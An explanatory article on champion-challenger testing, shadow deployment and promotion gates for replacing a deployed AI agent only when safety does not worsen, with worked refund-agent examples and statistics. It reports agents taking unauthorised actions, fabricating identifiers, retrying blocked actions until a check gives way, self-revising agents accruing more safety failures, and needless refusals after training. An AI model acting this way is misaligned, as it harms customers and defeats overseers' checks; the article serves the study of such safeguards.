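# Champion-Challenger and Shadow Evaluation: Replacing a Deployed AI System Only When Safety Does Not Get Worse

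## How a new version comes to replace the one in service

Champion-challenger evaluation is a method for deciding whether a new version of a system can replace the one in service. For example, an online shop might use a language model as a customer-service agent. The agent has access to the order database and the payment system, and it answers questions and issues refunds without waiting for a human. The developer has built an update with a newer model and a reworked prompt. On 1,000 recorded customer requests, the update resolves 870 and the current version resolves 820 (these figures are invented). The requests they fail to resolve make the choice less obvious.

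| Outcome in 1,000 cases | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Request resolved within the rules | 820 | 870 |
| Refund or other action that the agent should have withheld | 10 | 25 |
| Neither | 170 | 105 |

The update resolves 50 more requests than the current version but also takes 15 more wrong actions. If each resolved request earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a wrong refund lowers the average no more than a handover to a human colleague. The shop could deduct points for each wrong action, but then the result depends on the size of the deduction. The update scores higher than the current version if the deduction is less than 3⅓ points (50 ÷ 15) and lower if it is more. Customer ratings are an even worse guide, since a customer who receives money that the shop did not owe has little reason to complain.

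### The terms

The version in service is called the champion, and its proposed replacement is called the challenger. A challenger may have new weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), a new prompt, new tools or new surrounding software. A commit is an action with a lasting effect. For the refund agent, paying money back, cancelling an order and sending an email are all commits, but looking up a delivery date is not.

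In a safe completion, the agent does the task and breaks no safety or authorisation constraint. A refund agent, for example, checks the order, finds that the parcel never arrived, and returns the right amount to the right card. A false commit is a commit that the agent should have withheld. The refund may be wrong (£80 back on an £8 item), unauthorised (an amount that needs a manager's approval) or based on invalid evidence, such as a doctored receipt or a delivery record that the courier has since corrected. In a deferral, the agent refuses, asks for more information or hands over to a person instead of committing. "Safe completion" and "false commit" are not standard terms, and published evaluations often measure something close to them instead.

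Each case counts as a safe completion, a false commit, or neither. The third class covers deferrals and harmless failures, such as when the agent misreads the question and the customer gives up without losing anything. A case with any false commit is classed as a false commit, even if the agent also did what the customer wanted. Justified refusals count as deferrals, so neither version can reach a safe-completion rate of 100% on a test set with many undeserved claims.

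The three shares add up to one, so a developer has to track two of them. The false-commit rate alone is not enough, because an agent that hands over every request makes no false commits but does no work. Under a strict rule called safety dominance, the developer promotes the challenger only if its safe-completion rate is no lower than the champion's and its false-commit rate is no higher. The challenger in the table fails because it made 25 false commits and the champion made 10.

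### The stages, from freezing to rollback

The developer first freezes both versions, including their prompts and tool settings. The team can then list exactly what differs between them, and may find that an update everyone thought of as a new prompt also raises the refund limit.

Both versions then run on the replay set, a fixed collection of recorded or constructed cases, with a stand-in for the payment system so that no money moves. The run shows how the two behave on identical requests, which can't be determined from a list of changes. Lenders have an equivalent step. FICO's *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management*, a guide from the American credit-scoring company, recommends simulating a new lending strategy on historical data to see whether it is worth testing live.

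Next, the developer applies the promotion rule to the counts. The tests and the rule together form the promotion gate. The developer has to fix both in advance, because anyone who chooses a rule after seeing the results can usually find one that the challenger passes. Applying the rule shows whether extra completions came with extra false commits. Reading individual transcripts gives only an impression of this.

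A challenger that passes goes into shadow deployment, where it receives live inputs but only the champion's outputs take effect. This shows how the challenger handles current requests, including kinds that the replay set lacks. Recorded data go out of date in other fields too. *Time will tell*, a survey of consumer credit models by Thomas, Ho and Scherer, points out that lenders who use scorecards implicitly assume that customers' conduct predicts missed payments now as it did two or three years ago, when the lenders collected the data.

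In a canary release, the challenger serves a small share of real traffic and can be rolled back. Customers see its replies, which they never do in shadow evaluation, so the developer can observe for the first time how customers and outside systems react to it. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's guidance on running large services, gives the example of a faulty release that fails 20% of requests. With 5% of the traffic, it produces an overall error rate of 1% (0.20 × 0.05). An increase that small can be hard to notice among other errors, so Google splits the figures by version. It also prefers to compare the canary with the rest of the traffic over the same period, because a before-and-after comparison may compare a weekday with a weekend.

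A footnote in the chapter limits the calculation to availability and excludes incidents such as a data leak. This exclusion matters a lot for the refund agent, because a 5% share limits the number of wrong refunds, but a single large one could cost more than a day of failed requests.

Promotion gives the challenger all the traffic and makes it the new champion. Faults that occur only under full load, or only with a kind of customer missing from the canary share, can then appear. Continued monitoring catches harms that take longer to surface, such as a disputed card payment or a group of fraudsters learning which story the new agent accepts. In lending, the full impact of an action may take months or years to see, according to FICO's *Adaptive Control*.

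Rollback returns the previous champion to service, and it can help show whether a fault comes from the new version or from something else. If the wrong refunds stop, the update was probably responsible. If they continue, the cause may lie in the order database. *Canary Release* (2014), an article on Martin Fowler's programming site, describes rollback for ordinary web software as routing users back to the old version, but rerouting does not recover a refund that the agent has already paid.

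### Origins in lending and in software engineering

Consumer lenders were comparing champions with challengers long before anyone deployed a language model. Thomas and colleagues trace behavioural scoring, which predicts default from a customer's recent use of an account, to a system that Fair Isaac (now FICO) introduced for the retailer Montgomery Ward in the late 1960s. FICO dates TRIAD, its credit-management software with built-in champion-challenger testing, to the mid-1980s, though this is the company's own account.

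An early test of this kind took place in 1989 at GE Capital, a large credit-card lender. According to the American Economic Association's *The quiet revolution in debt collection* (2017), the company's researchers tested a computer model named PAYMENT against its collections managers. The managers handled some overdue accounts as they saw fit, while the model chose between a recorded message, a live call and no action for others. After a few months PAYMENT had recovered 7% more debt than the managers, an advantage that rose to about 9% once the researchers counted the savings from leaving more customers alone. The developers' own paper, *Managing Consumer Credit Delinquency in the US Economy*, reports that GE Capital adopted the resulting allocations across its credit business, which had more than $12 billion outstanding. Neither source uses the words champion and challenger, but the test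 followed that design by running existing practice and its possible replacement at the same time on separate accounts.

Thomas and colleagues describe the established form of the method, in which a lender splits its customers at random, keeps most of them on the existing collections policy, and tries the new policy on a much smaller group until it is clear which works better. Bank supervisors were using the term by March 2007. In the *Glossary* of its manual for examiners of credit-card lenders, the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, defines champion/challenger strategies as ways to test alternatives against an existing strategy.

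The lenders' method differs from a safety gate in how the winner is chosen. FICO would promote a challenger that shows clear gains on possible measures such as profitability, traffic, costs and accuracy. On a measure like profitability, a strategy that produces more defaults can still win if it earns enough elsewhere. The lender's challenger also acts on real customers throughout the live test, typically on less than 10% of the traffic according to FICO, so the test is closer to a canary release than to shadow running.

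Software engineers adopted staged release for the sake of reliability. In Google's experience, new program versions and configuration changes trigger most incidents, and test environments never match production completely. *Canary Release*, published in June 2014, covers a practice that was already established by then and is also known as phased or incremental rollout. The name comes from the caged birds that warned miners of toxic gas. The article refers readers to *Continuous Delivery*, the 2010 book by Jez Humble and Dave Farley. It also mentions that Facebook used several canaries in succession, with the first visible only to its own employees, and that IMVU pioneered automatic rollback whenever a business measure fell by a statistically significant amount. Google's chapter uses the term "teeing" for shadow running, in which engineers copy live traffic to a second system and discard that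 system's responses.

The software practice of finishing canary rollouts quickly also suits refund agents badly. *Canary Release* advises against using a canary for A/B testing (an experiment that compares two variants on separate groups of users), partly because such a test can take days to reach statistical significance, while a canary rollout should finish in minutes or hours. That is long enough to notice a release that crashes, but too short to learn much about rare events. At the rates in the table, 100 canary cases would contain on average one false commit if the champion handled them and two and a half if the challenger did, a difference that chance alone could produce or hide.

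### Why language-model agents are harder to compare

Google's worked example uses a web server's response codes to judge a release, and these usually show when a request has failed. A wrong refund still returns a success code because the payment system did exactly what the agent instructed, so someone has to check the case against the order and the shop's rules before counting it as a false commit. This makes measurement slower and more open to dispute than in most software releases, even before accounting for differences between the two versions.

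Those differences also vary from run to run. A language model usually composes a reply by drawing one fragment of text after another from a probability distribution, so the same version can grant a refund on one run and refuse it on the next. If an agent handles a certain case correctly in 90% of runs, two independent runs will disagree about 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A negative flip, meaning a case that the champion handled correctly and the challenger gets wrong, may be a real regression or chance, and a developer who runs each case once cannot tell which. Conversation widens the differences further. Google notes that a canary's response may change the next request from the same client, and with a customer-service agent this happens in nearly every exchange, because the customer answers whatever the agent has just written.

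Engineers usually handle this kind of uncertainty by keeping changes small. Google recommends small, self-contained releases, and FICO describes a challenger that differs from the champion in one respect, which helps testers identify the cause of any difference in results. But a small change to a language-model agent can have a large effect, because every reply depends on the same weights and the whole prompt. An instruction to refund late parcels faster may also make the agent more likely to accept a doctored receipt, and further training on refund conversations may change how it handles cancellations. The developer therefore has to test more than the behaviour the update was meant to improve.

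Google warns that sending artificial traffic to a billing system can be dangerous because the system might start charging real customers through their card providers. It also acknowledges that avoiding the dangerous paths leaves them untested. In a refund agent, false commits happen on those paths. If the champion and challenger both acted on the same live request, the customer could receive the refund twice. A stand-in for the payment system prevents that and records what the challenger tried to do, but the developer does not learn whether the bank would have stopped the payment or what the customer would have tried next.

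## The safety-dominance rule and its alternatives

With S for the safe-completion rate and F for the false-commit rate, both measured on the same cases, safety dominance consists of two conditions:

S(new) ≥ S(old) and F(new) ≤ F(old)

Test results show why neither condition is enough alone. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which an agent proposes a change to a computer system, such as restarting a job or granting someone access, and a gate decides whether the change goes ahead. A gate that deferred every decision to a person had unsafe-execution and safe-completion rates of 0% on the test tasks. A gate that executed every proposal completed 55.7% of tasks safely and acted unsafely in 44.2%. A developer who checked only S would count replacing the first gate with the second as an improvement, despite the increase in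 unsafe actions.

Versions that make no false commits can still differ greatly in how much work they do. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) changed the data an agent was relying on after the agent read it but before it acted, then compared three guards that could block the action. One guard blocked after any change in the system, another blocked if the relevant record had a new version number, and the third rechecked whether the conditions for a safe action still held. None of them let an unsafe write through in 3,520 scripted decisions each, but their safe completion rates were 29.0%, 38.1% and 74.4% respectively. Under the dominance rule, the third guard could replace either of the others, but neither could replace it. Its record of no unsafe writes covers only the hazards it was written for, and all five other hazards tested got past it.

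### One example with four versions

In the following invented example, a shop runs its champion and three challengers on the same 1,000 requests.

| Version | Safe completions | False commits | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champion | 820 | 12 | 168 |
| A | 860 | 15 | 125 |
| B | 825 | 9 | 166 |
| C | 700 | 2 | 298 |

A acts more readily than the champion and fails the rule because it makes three more false commits. C hands over far more requests and fails because it completes 120 fewer. Only B passes, if the counts are taken at face value. Chance alone could produce a gap as small as 12 to 9.

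The usual alternative is a single score, S − wF, where w is the number of safe completions the developer would give up to avoid one false commit. A gains 40 completions and adds 3 false commits, so it beats the champion if 40 − 3w > 0, or w < 13.3. C loses 120 completions and avoids 10 false commits, so it beats the champion if w > 12. A manager who sets w at 10 would promote A and reject C, while a colleague who sets it at 15 would do the opposite. Both would promote B, because its advantage over the champion, 5 + 3w, is positive for any w ≥ 0.

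In general, a challenger dominates the champion exactly when its score is at least as high as the champion's for every non-negative w. The proof starts from the change in score, ΔS − wΔF, where ΔS and ΔF are the challenger's rates minus the champion's.

If the challenger dominates, then ΔS ≥ 0 and ΔF ≤ 0, so the change in score, ΔS − wΔF, is at least zero for every non-negative w. Conversely, suppose the score does not fall for any non-negative w. Setting w to zero gives ΔS ≥ 0. If ΔF were positive, any w greater than ΔS ÷ ΔF would make the change negative, which contradicts the assumption. So ΔF ≤ 0, and the challenger dominates.

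People who disagree about w can therefore still agree to promote a dominating challenger, as long as they all consider a safe completion better than "neither" and "neither" at least as good as a false commit. That order is reasonable for refunds but can fail elsewhere. If a bank's agent hands over a request to freeze a stolen card and nobody reads it until morning, the deferral may do more damage than freezing the wrong card would have. A developer in that position should count the missed freeze as a separate harm, not as "neither".

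An exact copy of the champion also passes the rule, since both conditions allow ties. A developer who wants a reason for every change can require an improvement on at least one measure. The promotion gate in *GUI-HARVEST* (2026), a method for improving agents that operate graphical interfaces, requires that the agent's score not fall on either of two sets of tasks and that it rise on at least one. Both scores measure usefulness, so the gate is structured like the safety-dominance rule but doesn't test safety.

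### Weighted scores, hard limits and tolerances

The main alternatives give different verdicts on the same three challengers. The parameters in this table are again invented.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety dominance | fails | passes | fails |
| Higher score than the champion, w = 5 | passes | passes | fails |
| Higher score than the champion, w = 20 | fails | passes | passes |
| At most 15 false commits, then most completions | chosen | allowed | allowed |
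| At most 5 per 1,000 worse on either count | passes | passes | fails |

A weighted score works best when the developer can express both outcomes in the same unit and recover from the errors. Suppose each safe completion saves the shop £4 compared with a handover, and each wrong refund costs £20 more than a handover. Then w is 5, and per 1,000 requests A is worth £100 more than the champion (40 × £4 − 3 × £20) and £20 more than B. A shop that can absorb an occasional wrong refund would give up this money by insisting on dominance.

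A combined score gives each of its parts a weight, even if nobody chose the weights deliberately. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) describes a gate that lets a retrained network intrusion detector replace the current one only if its balanced accuracy is higher by a set margin. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of attacks the detector catches and the share of harmless traffic it lets through. A detector that catches 93% of attacks instead of 95% would still score higher if it let through 96% of harmless traffic instead of 90%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed attack does, which the formula leaves out.

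*SEABench* (2026) reports a real trade like A's. The benchmark tests agents that revise themselves through experience against versions that do not. The revised agents completed 340 of 720 tasks, compared with 257 for the originals, but they also had more safety failures, 1,105 compared with 833, with 3,435 attempts for each group. The revised agents would fail the dominance rule. They might pass or fail under a weighted score, but a break-even weight like the 13.3 above cannot be calculated because the completions and failures come from different sets of runs.

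With a hard limit, the developer doesn't have to choose a weight. The developer discards every version whose false-commit rate is above the limit, then picks the remaining version that completes the most requests. This suits a shop whose insurer or regulator has fixed a maximum error rate. It also helps when the champion is too cautious. If C were in service, none of the other three versions could replace it under the dominance rule, because they all make more than two false commits. With a limit of 12 per 1,000, the shop could move from C to B and complete 125 more requests.

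The same freedom lets harm grow up to the limit. With a limit of 15, the shop could go from C to A and make more than seven times as many false commits, and the rule would not penalize the change. The choice of limit also matters. Zheng, Li and colleagues tried candidate policies in order from cautious to permissive and kept the last one that stayed within a target rate of unsafe executions. With a target of 5%, the chosen policy acted unsafely in 1.9% of test tasks and completed 38.2% safely. With targets of 1% and 2%, they had too few calibration tasks to confirm that any policy qualified, so the system deferred nearly everything. The 5% target also failed for some kinds of fault missing from the calibration data, where the rate of unsafe executions reached 16% and 26%.

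A third option is to tolerate small losses. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a rule with three parts. The candidate must improve on the current version by a meaningful amount on at least one main objective. It may lose no more than a fixed margin on each protected capability. It must also pass mandatory checks, for example on tool permissions, and no gain in score can make up for a failed check. Tolerance makes sense when a loss is too small to matter, or when allowing no loss at all would block a large gain because of one ambiguous case in a thousand.

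Small losses can add up, though. If each new version is allowed to make three more false commits per 1,000 than the one before, ten promotions could take the shop from 12 to 42. Lonkar therefore compares protected capabilities with a fixed reference version, so losses cannot accumulate while the reference stays the same. If the developer replaces the reference, the new one must pass a comparison with the old one, called a bridge test. Lonkar proves that the total loss relative to the first reference is at most the current margin plus the sum of all the bridge tolerances. If the margin and each bridge tolerance are 3 per 1,000, the shop's worst case after four changes of reference is 27 false commits per 1,000 (12 + 3 + 4 × 3). If they are all zero, the worst case stays at 12 after any number of changes.

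Lonkar tested the framework only in a statistical simulation, with a margin of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same margin on the shop's false-commit rate would allow up to 200 more wrong actions per 1,000 requests, so a margin that works for a general capability score may be useless for rare harms.

*Mi-Memory* (2026), a memory system for personal assistants, handles drift differently. Its gate rejects a candidate if results on cases that were reliably correct worsen beyond a set tolerance. If the version in service later falls too far below the best one ever accepted, the system restores that best version, so the comparison point can only move up.

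Whether a loss counts as small may also depend on which tasks the developer measures. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) discusses SafeEvolve, a defence that repairs or retires unsafe skills an agent has stored. It reduced unsafe retrieval of skills from 35.33% to 8.67%. Success on harmless tasks fell from 58.44% to 58.00% while the agent was learning, but from 53.33% to 40.67% when it reused its skills in later sessions. With a tolerance of one percentage point, SafeEvolve would pass on the first measure and fail on the second.

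### The objection that the rule is too strict

The main objection to dominance is that it blocks trade-offs most people would accept. Zheng, Li and colleagues also tested their gates on a working database, in 216 episodes per policy. Committing every proposal gave 79.2% safe completions and 20.8% unsafe executions. A policy that chose between several checks, combined with a partial guard in the database, cut unsafe executions to 4.2% but completed only 68.5% of episodes safely. It fails the dominance test, although it removes four-fifths of the unsafe executions. Progress could stop if every available improvement on one measure made the other measure worse, as it would for a shop that had started with C.

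Defenders of the rule can reply that a developer may repair a challenger that fails. A completes 40 more requests than the champion, so it can hand some over to staff without falling below the champion's total. A would pass if it handed over a group of requests, such as all refunds above £200, that contained at least 3 of its 15 false commits and no more than 40 of its 860 safe completions. The team could select this group imprecisely, because as few as 3 in every 43 of the intercepted cases need to be real errors.

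The database test included a repair of this kind, a full guard that checked every safety condition in the same transaction that carried out the change. It had no unsafe executions in 216 episodes and completed 81.0% of tasks safely, so it dominates the plain commits on both measures. Such a guard is possible only if the target system can check all the conditions itself. A refund system, for example, can check the amount and the order number but may not be able to tell whether a receipt is genuine.

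The rule also lets a manager make exceptions. A manager who promotes A has accepted that avoiding one wrong action is worth less than 13.3 completed requests, and can put that judgement on record. Recording it is useful because the people who gain and the people who lose are often different. The 40 customers who get a quicker answer do not compensate someone whose order the agent wrongly cancelled. Treating such trades as exceptions also keeps routine updates from gradually reducing safety, because a series of promotions that each satisfy the rule can never leave the service worse than the first version on either measure.

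These replies do not fully answer the objection. If no repair is available and the current version does serious harm, waiting for a dominating challenger prolongs that harm. The developer can limit the damage by treating restrictions separately from promotions. A shop that discovers many false refunds could revoke the agent's access to the payment system the same day, even though the agent would complete fewer tasks. The strict rule would then apply to updates that keep or extend what the agent may do.

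### Severity and user groups

The rule as stated counts every false commit equally. Suppose the champion's 12 false commits are all overpayments of about £8. Eight of B's nine are similar, but the ninth is a £6,000 payment to a fraudster. B passes because it has fewer false commits, yet the shop loses about £96 with the champion and more than £6,000 with B.

Severity weights would show the problem. If a small error counts as 1 and a grave one as g, the champion's total harm is 12 and B's is 8 + g, so B is worse if g is greater than 4. But the shop then has to agree on g, and dominance was attractive because it required no agreement on weights. The shop can avoid this by testing each severity class separately and requiring that the false-commit rate not rise in any of them. B fails because it makes one grave error and the champion makes none. The earlier proof carries over with one weight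 per class: a challenger passes all the tests exactly when no set of non-negative weights would make it score lower than the champion.

Testing each severity level separately can be stricter than intended. If a champion makes two grave errors and ten small ones, a challenger with no grave errors and eleven small ones fails because of the extra small error. When everyone agrees that grave errors are at least as bad as small ones, the developer can instead compare running totals, starting with the most severe errors. Grave errors fall from two to zero, and errors of any severity fall from twelve to eleven, so the challenger passes. B still fails because its grave errors increase.

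Totals can hide a shift between groups of users in the same way. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 requests are in English and 100 are in Polish. The champion makes 10 false commits in English and 2 in Polish, and the challenger makes 4 and 5. The total falls from 12 to 9, but the rate for Polish-speaking customers rises from 2% to 5%. To prevent this, a developer has to apply both halves of the rule within each group, so that the agent cannot get safer for one group by refusing to serve it.

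Each added condition gives a good update another way to fail. With three severity classes and five groups, there are 15 tests for false commits and 5 for safe completions, and many would have so few cases that chance could decide the result. A sensible developer would test only the groups and harms that raise a specific concern, and would choose them before the run.

### Totals and individual cases

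B completes five more requests than the champion, but this does not mean that it handles the champion's 820 correctly and adds five. It might gain 45 requests and lose 40. The difference between the two safe-completion rates is always the share of cases gained minus the share lost, and the dominance rule restricts only that difference. The lost cases are the negative flips, and Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define their rate for image classifiers as

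NFR = (number of cases that the old model gets right and the new model gets wrong) ÷ N

where N is the number of all cases, including those that the old model got wrong. They trained the same network twice from different random starting points. Both versions reached 78.3% accuracy, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If gains and losses were equal, replacing one with the other would produce a negative flip rate of 5.2% with no change in accuracy. Even a move from AlexNet, an early image classifier, to a far more accurate network still caused a rate of about 3%.

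A higher error rate allows more flips, so Yan and colleagues also calculate a relative rate. They divide the NFR by the flip rate expected if the two models made errors independently, which is the old model's accuracy times the new model's error rate. In one experiment, the old model was right on 69.76% of images and the new one was wrong on 30.29%, so independent errors would produce flips on about 21.1%. The actual rate was 6.44%, or 30% of the expected rate.

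They then trained the new model to imitate the old one, mainly on images that the old one had classified correctly. This reduced negative flips to 2.35%. The new model's error rate was 30.47%, slightly above the old model's 30.24%, so a developer who compared only error rates would have rejected the version with far fewer negative flips.

The same pattern occurs in language models. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FlipGuard*, studied models before and after training on human preferences. They counted a negative flip when a judge rated the new answer worse than the old one. In one experiment on helpful and harmless dialogue, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the trained model had a win rate of 56.0% and a negative flip rate of 24.1%. Some of the negative flips were needless refusals. When asked for the toughest questions in the world, one model listed examples before training but avoided a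 direct answer afterward.

For a refund agent, the kind of flip matters as much as the number. A flip from a safe completion to a handover takes up staff time, but a flip from a safe completion to a false commit does harm. B could have fixed all 12 of the champion's false commits and made 9 new ones on requests that the champion handled correctly. A developer who reads those 9 transcripts may find a common cause that isn't visible in the drop from 12 to 9.

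Some gates automatically reject a candidate that does worse on individual cases. The one in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) replays up to three earlier failures and two earlier successes, and discards the candidate if it does worse on any of them by more than a set amount, even if it improves elsewhere. This works for a few cases that the agent must never get wrong, such as a known fraud script. Banning all negative flips would be impractical for a language-model agent, because even an exact copy of the champion would produce some by chance.

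### What to count and what to divide by

A benchmark's ordinary success rate is a poor substitute for S, because it can include tasks the agent completed by breaking the rules. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured this on τ-bench, a set of simulated airline and retail customer-service tasks. They call a completed task a safe success if the agent broke no safety rule, and an unsafe success otherwise, so the two rates add up to the ordinary success rate. In one comparison, they tested a basic agent against a version that planned each step and checked each action before carrying it out. The following results are for airline tasks with GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

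| Share of airline tasks | Basic agent | Agent with planning and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28.7% | 26.0% |
| Safe success | 0.7% | 5.3% |
| Unsafe success | 28.0% | 20.7% |

The checked agent has a lower overall success rate than the unchecked one. However, it has more safe successes and fewer unsafe ones, so it would pass a dominance rule based on those two counts. The evidence is thin, because in 150 runs per version the unchecked agent had 1 safe success and the checked agent had 8. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that nobody has independently replicated the paper's main finding, that blocking unsafe actions rarely leads to safe completion, and rates the certainty of that finding "Very Low".

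The unsafe-success rate also excludes false commits in tasks that the agent fails, such as when it cancels the wrong booking and then doesn't complete the task. The number of excluded false commits may be large. Across three versions of the airline agent with GLM-4-9B, 68.9% of runs contained fabricated data or identifiers, while unsafe successes averaged about 23%, so most of these violations happened in tasks that the agent did not complete. Using the violation rate instead would overcount false commits, since an agent that looks up an invented customer number has broken a rule but may have changed nothing.

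The choice of denominator can change whether a challenger passes. Suppose that in 1,000 cases a challenger makes 900 safe completions and 13 false commits, compared with 820 and 12 for the champion from the table, and that each completion or false commit involves one executed action. Per task, false commits rise from 1.2% to 1.3%, so the challenger fails. Per executed action, they fall from 1.44% (12 ÷ 832) to 1.42% (13 ÷ 913), so it passes. An agent can also lower its rate per action just by taking more actions. For example, sending a confirmation email after every refund roughly doubles the number of actions and roughly halves the error rate, without preventing any wrong refunds.

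Developers of safety checks often measure the share of unsafe proposals that the check lets through. Suppose the champion proposes 40 unsafe actions and the check stops 28, leaving 12. A challenger proposes 100 and the check stops 80, leaving 20. The share that gets through falls from 30% to 20%, but the number of customers harmed rises by two-thirds.

Zheng, Li and colleagues report these rates separately, and their results show how to convert one into the other. In their test, 44.2% of proposals would have been unsafe. A vote between two models that read the same data approved 62.9% of those, so unsafe executions came to 27.8% of tasks (0.442 × 0.629). When the second model read an independent source, the vote approved 22.9% and unsafe executions fell to 10.1%. The conversion depends on the share of proposals that are unsafe, which can change with a new version. A developer comparing whole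 agents should therefore base the promotion decision on false commits per task and use the other rates to find the cause of a difference.

A high interception rate can mislead for another reason. Sah and colleagues report that the check intercepted 94.1% of rule-breaking proposals by the larger of their two models in retail tasks, yet safe successes stayed below 1%. Their system let an action through after three rejections in a row, so an agent that kept trying could add three interceptions to the count and still carry out the forbidden action. This happened rarely, and more often the agent failed to find a permitted way to finish the task.

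### Why the rule needs an absolute ceiling

Comparing a challenger with the champion cannot show whether the champion is good enough. In the database test by Zheng, Li and colleagues, one policy checked some of the safety conditions shortly before each change. Compared with plain commits, it raised safe completions from 79.2% to 80.6% and cut unsafe executions from 20.8% to 16.2%. The policy passes the dominance rule even though it still acts unsafely in about one episode in six.

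The developer can close this gap with a third condition, F(new) ≤ c, where c is the highest false-commit rate the service may ever have. AI laboratories also use absolute thresholds in their release policies. The dominance condition still applies, because a shop whose champion's rate is far below c should not let errors rise just because they would stay below c.

A ceiling can do harm if it applies only to challengers. With c at 5%, the developer would reject the policy with 16.2% unsafe executions and keep the one with 20.8%. The ceiling therefore has to apply to the champion too. If the champion exceeds it, the developer should restrict the service, for example by requiring human approval for each refund, until a version meets the limit.

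### Measures for agents that update themselves

Some agents add to their own memory, skills or instructions as they work, so they may go through hundreds of small promotions without a person reviewing each one. A dominance test covers only one replacement at a time. Chen and colleagues argue that an update should not be promoted just because evidence shows it is useful, and they propose three measures for the whole sequence of promotions.

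The safe promotion rate is the share of an agent's promotions that pass a declared safety test. If an agent promotes 20 updates and 18 pass, the rate is 90%. An agent that has made no promotions has no rate, and according to the survey, this should not be reported as perfect safety. Updates that nobody could assess need a separate count. Like errors per action, the rate can be diluted, since 80 trivial wording changes would raise it from 90% to 98% while the two unsafe updates stayed in place.

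Boundary drift measures how far an agent's decisions have moved from those of its first version on a fixed set of safety questions. The developer has to choose the distance measure in advance. A simple choice is the share of changed answers, so if 12 of 200 decisions differ, the drift is 6%. This figure doesn't show whether the decisions got better or worse. The agent might now refuse 12 fraudulent claims it used to accept, or accept 12 it used to refuse, so someone has to compare the changed answers with the correct ones. Because every version is compared with the first, a gradual shift shows up even if each update looked harmless.

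Negative-evidence coverage is the share of observed refusals, failures, corrections and near misses that the agent keeps or consults when it selects an update. If a refund agent has 50 such experiences and uses 10, its coverage is 20%. Low coverage suggests that the agent learns mainly from refunds that went through and loses the record of why it refused others. High coverage can also be misleading if the agent had no chance to refuse in its setting and so produced little negative evidence.

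Chen and colleagues present all three as proposals, not established metrics. They also recommend reporting how often an agent correctly gives up on impossible tasks alongside how often it gives up on tasks it could have done within its authority. An agent that abandons everything would score 100% on both, so the second rate shows excessive caution, as S does in the dominance rule. If the scoring method changes along with the agent, a better score may come from the new method, so they advise developers to record the versions of the agent and the scoring method and keep the safety questions fixed.

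## What statistical theory says a gate can guarantee

The four-version example gives observed rates from a single set of 1,000 requests. Customers' experience depends on the true rates, meaning the shares of safe completions and false commits over an unlimited number of similar requests. When errors are rare, observed and true rates can differ a lot. An agent with a true false-commit rate of 1.2% makes 12 false commits per 1,000 requests on average, but any number from 6 to 19 would be unremarkable. Challenger B made 9 false commits and the champion made 12, so B may be safer than the champion, equally safe or more dangerous.

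### Testing the cases that changed

Both versions ran on the same requests, so the developer can compare them case by case. Suppose B fixes 7 of the champion's 12 false commits and adds 4 new ones.

| | B makes a false commit | B makes none |
|---|---|---|
| Champion makes a false commit | 5 | 7 |
| Champion makes none | 4 | 984 |

The two versions performed equally well in 989 cases, so these cases don't help show which is safer. McNemar's test uses only the other 11. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for assessing clinical AI, describes the test as suited to comparing two classifiers on the same dataset.

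If the two versions had the same true rate, each changed case would be equally likely to be a fix or a regression, like a coin toss. The chance of 4 or fewer regressions in 11 tosses is

(1 + 11 + 55 + 165 + 330) ÷ 2¹¹ = 562 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 0.27

A result this favourable to B would therefore occur by chance in about 27% of tests, so the data do not show that B is safer. To meet the usual 5% standard, B would need at least 9 fixes among the 11 changed cases. The calculation also allows for random variation between runs, because an exact copy of the champion would change some answers too, but its fixes and regressions would be equally likely.

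*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) considers this exact version of the test somewhat too cautious and recommends the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives B a p-value of 0.19. For larger numbers of changes, a shortcut is to divide the squared difference between gains and losses by their sum. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* uses the shortcut for 20 or more changed cases and the mid-p version for fewer. If B gained 45 safe completions and lost 40, the shortcut gives 25 ÷ 85 ≈ 0.3, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the two-sided 5% level.

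A developer who only compares the counts of false commits can accept a more dangerous challenger or reject an equally safe one. Suppose B is more dangerous than the champion, and each changed case is a regression with probability 0.6. With 11 changed cases, B would still show no increase in false commits about 25% of the time. If B were exactly as safe as the champion, it would fail the comparison half the time. With a test set ten times as large and 110 changed cases, the developer would accept the more dangerous B only about 2% of the time, but would still reject an equally safe B nearly half the time.

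### Ruling out a harmful increase

A p-value of 0.27 does not show that B is as safe as the champion either, because dangerous challengers often get large p-values too when the test set is small. A non-inferiority test instead requires evidence that the challenger is not worse by more than a margin the developer chooses. The developer promotes the challenger only if the upper confidence bound on the worsening is below that margin.

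B's false commits fell by 3 per 1,000. The standard error is about √11, or 3.3 per 1,000, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on the change is −3 + 1.645 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5 per 1,000. This approximation is rough with only 11 changed cases, and an exact calculation gives an upper bound of about 3.3 per 1,000. With either bound, B passes if the margin is 5 per 1,000 and fails if it is 1.

The developer has to set the margin before the run and should base it on how much harm the shop could accept. At 100,000 requests a month, a margin of 1 per 1,000 allows up to 100 more wrong actions a month. Small margins need large test sets. If the challenger is in fact exactly as safe as the champion and 1.1% of cases change, as they did with B, an 80% chance of passing requires roughly 6.2 × 0.011 ÷ margin² cases.

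| Margin for false commits | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 5 per 1,000 | 2,700 |
| 2 per 1,000 | 17,000 |
| 1 per 1,000 | 68,000 |

With a margin of zero, the developer requires proof that the challenger is safer, and an exact copy of the champion would pass only about 5% of the time. Safety dominance allows the two systems to be equally safe, but no finite test can confirm that they are. A developer who wants statistical assurance must therefore either accept a small margin or require a demonstrated improvement.

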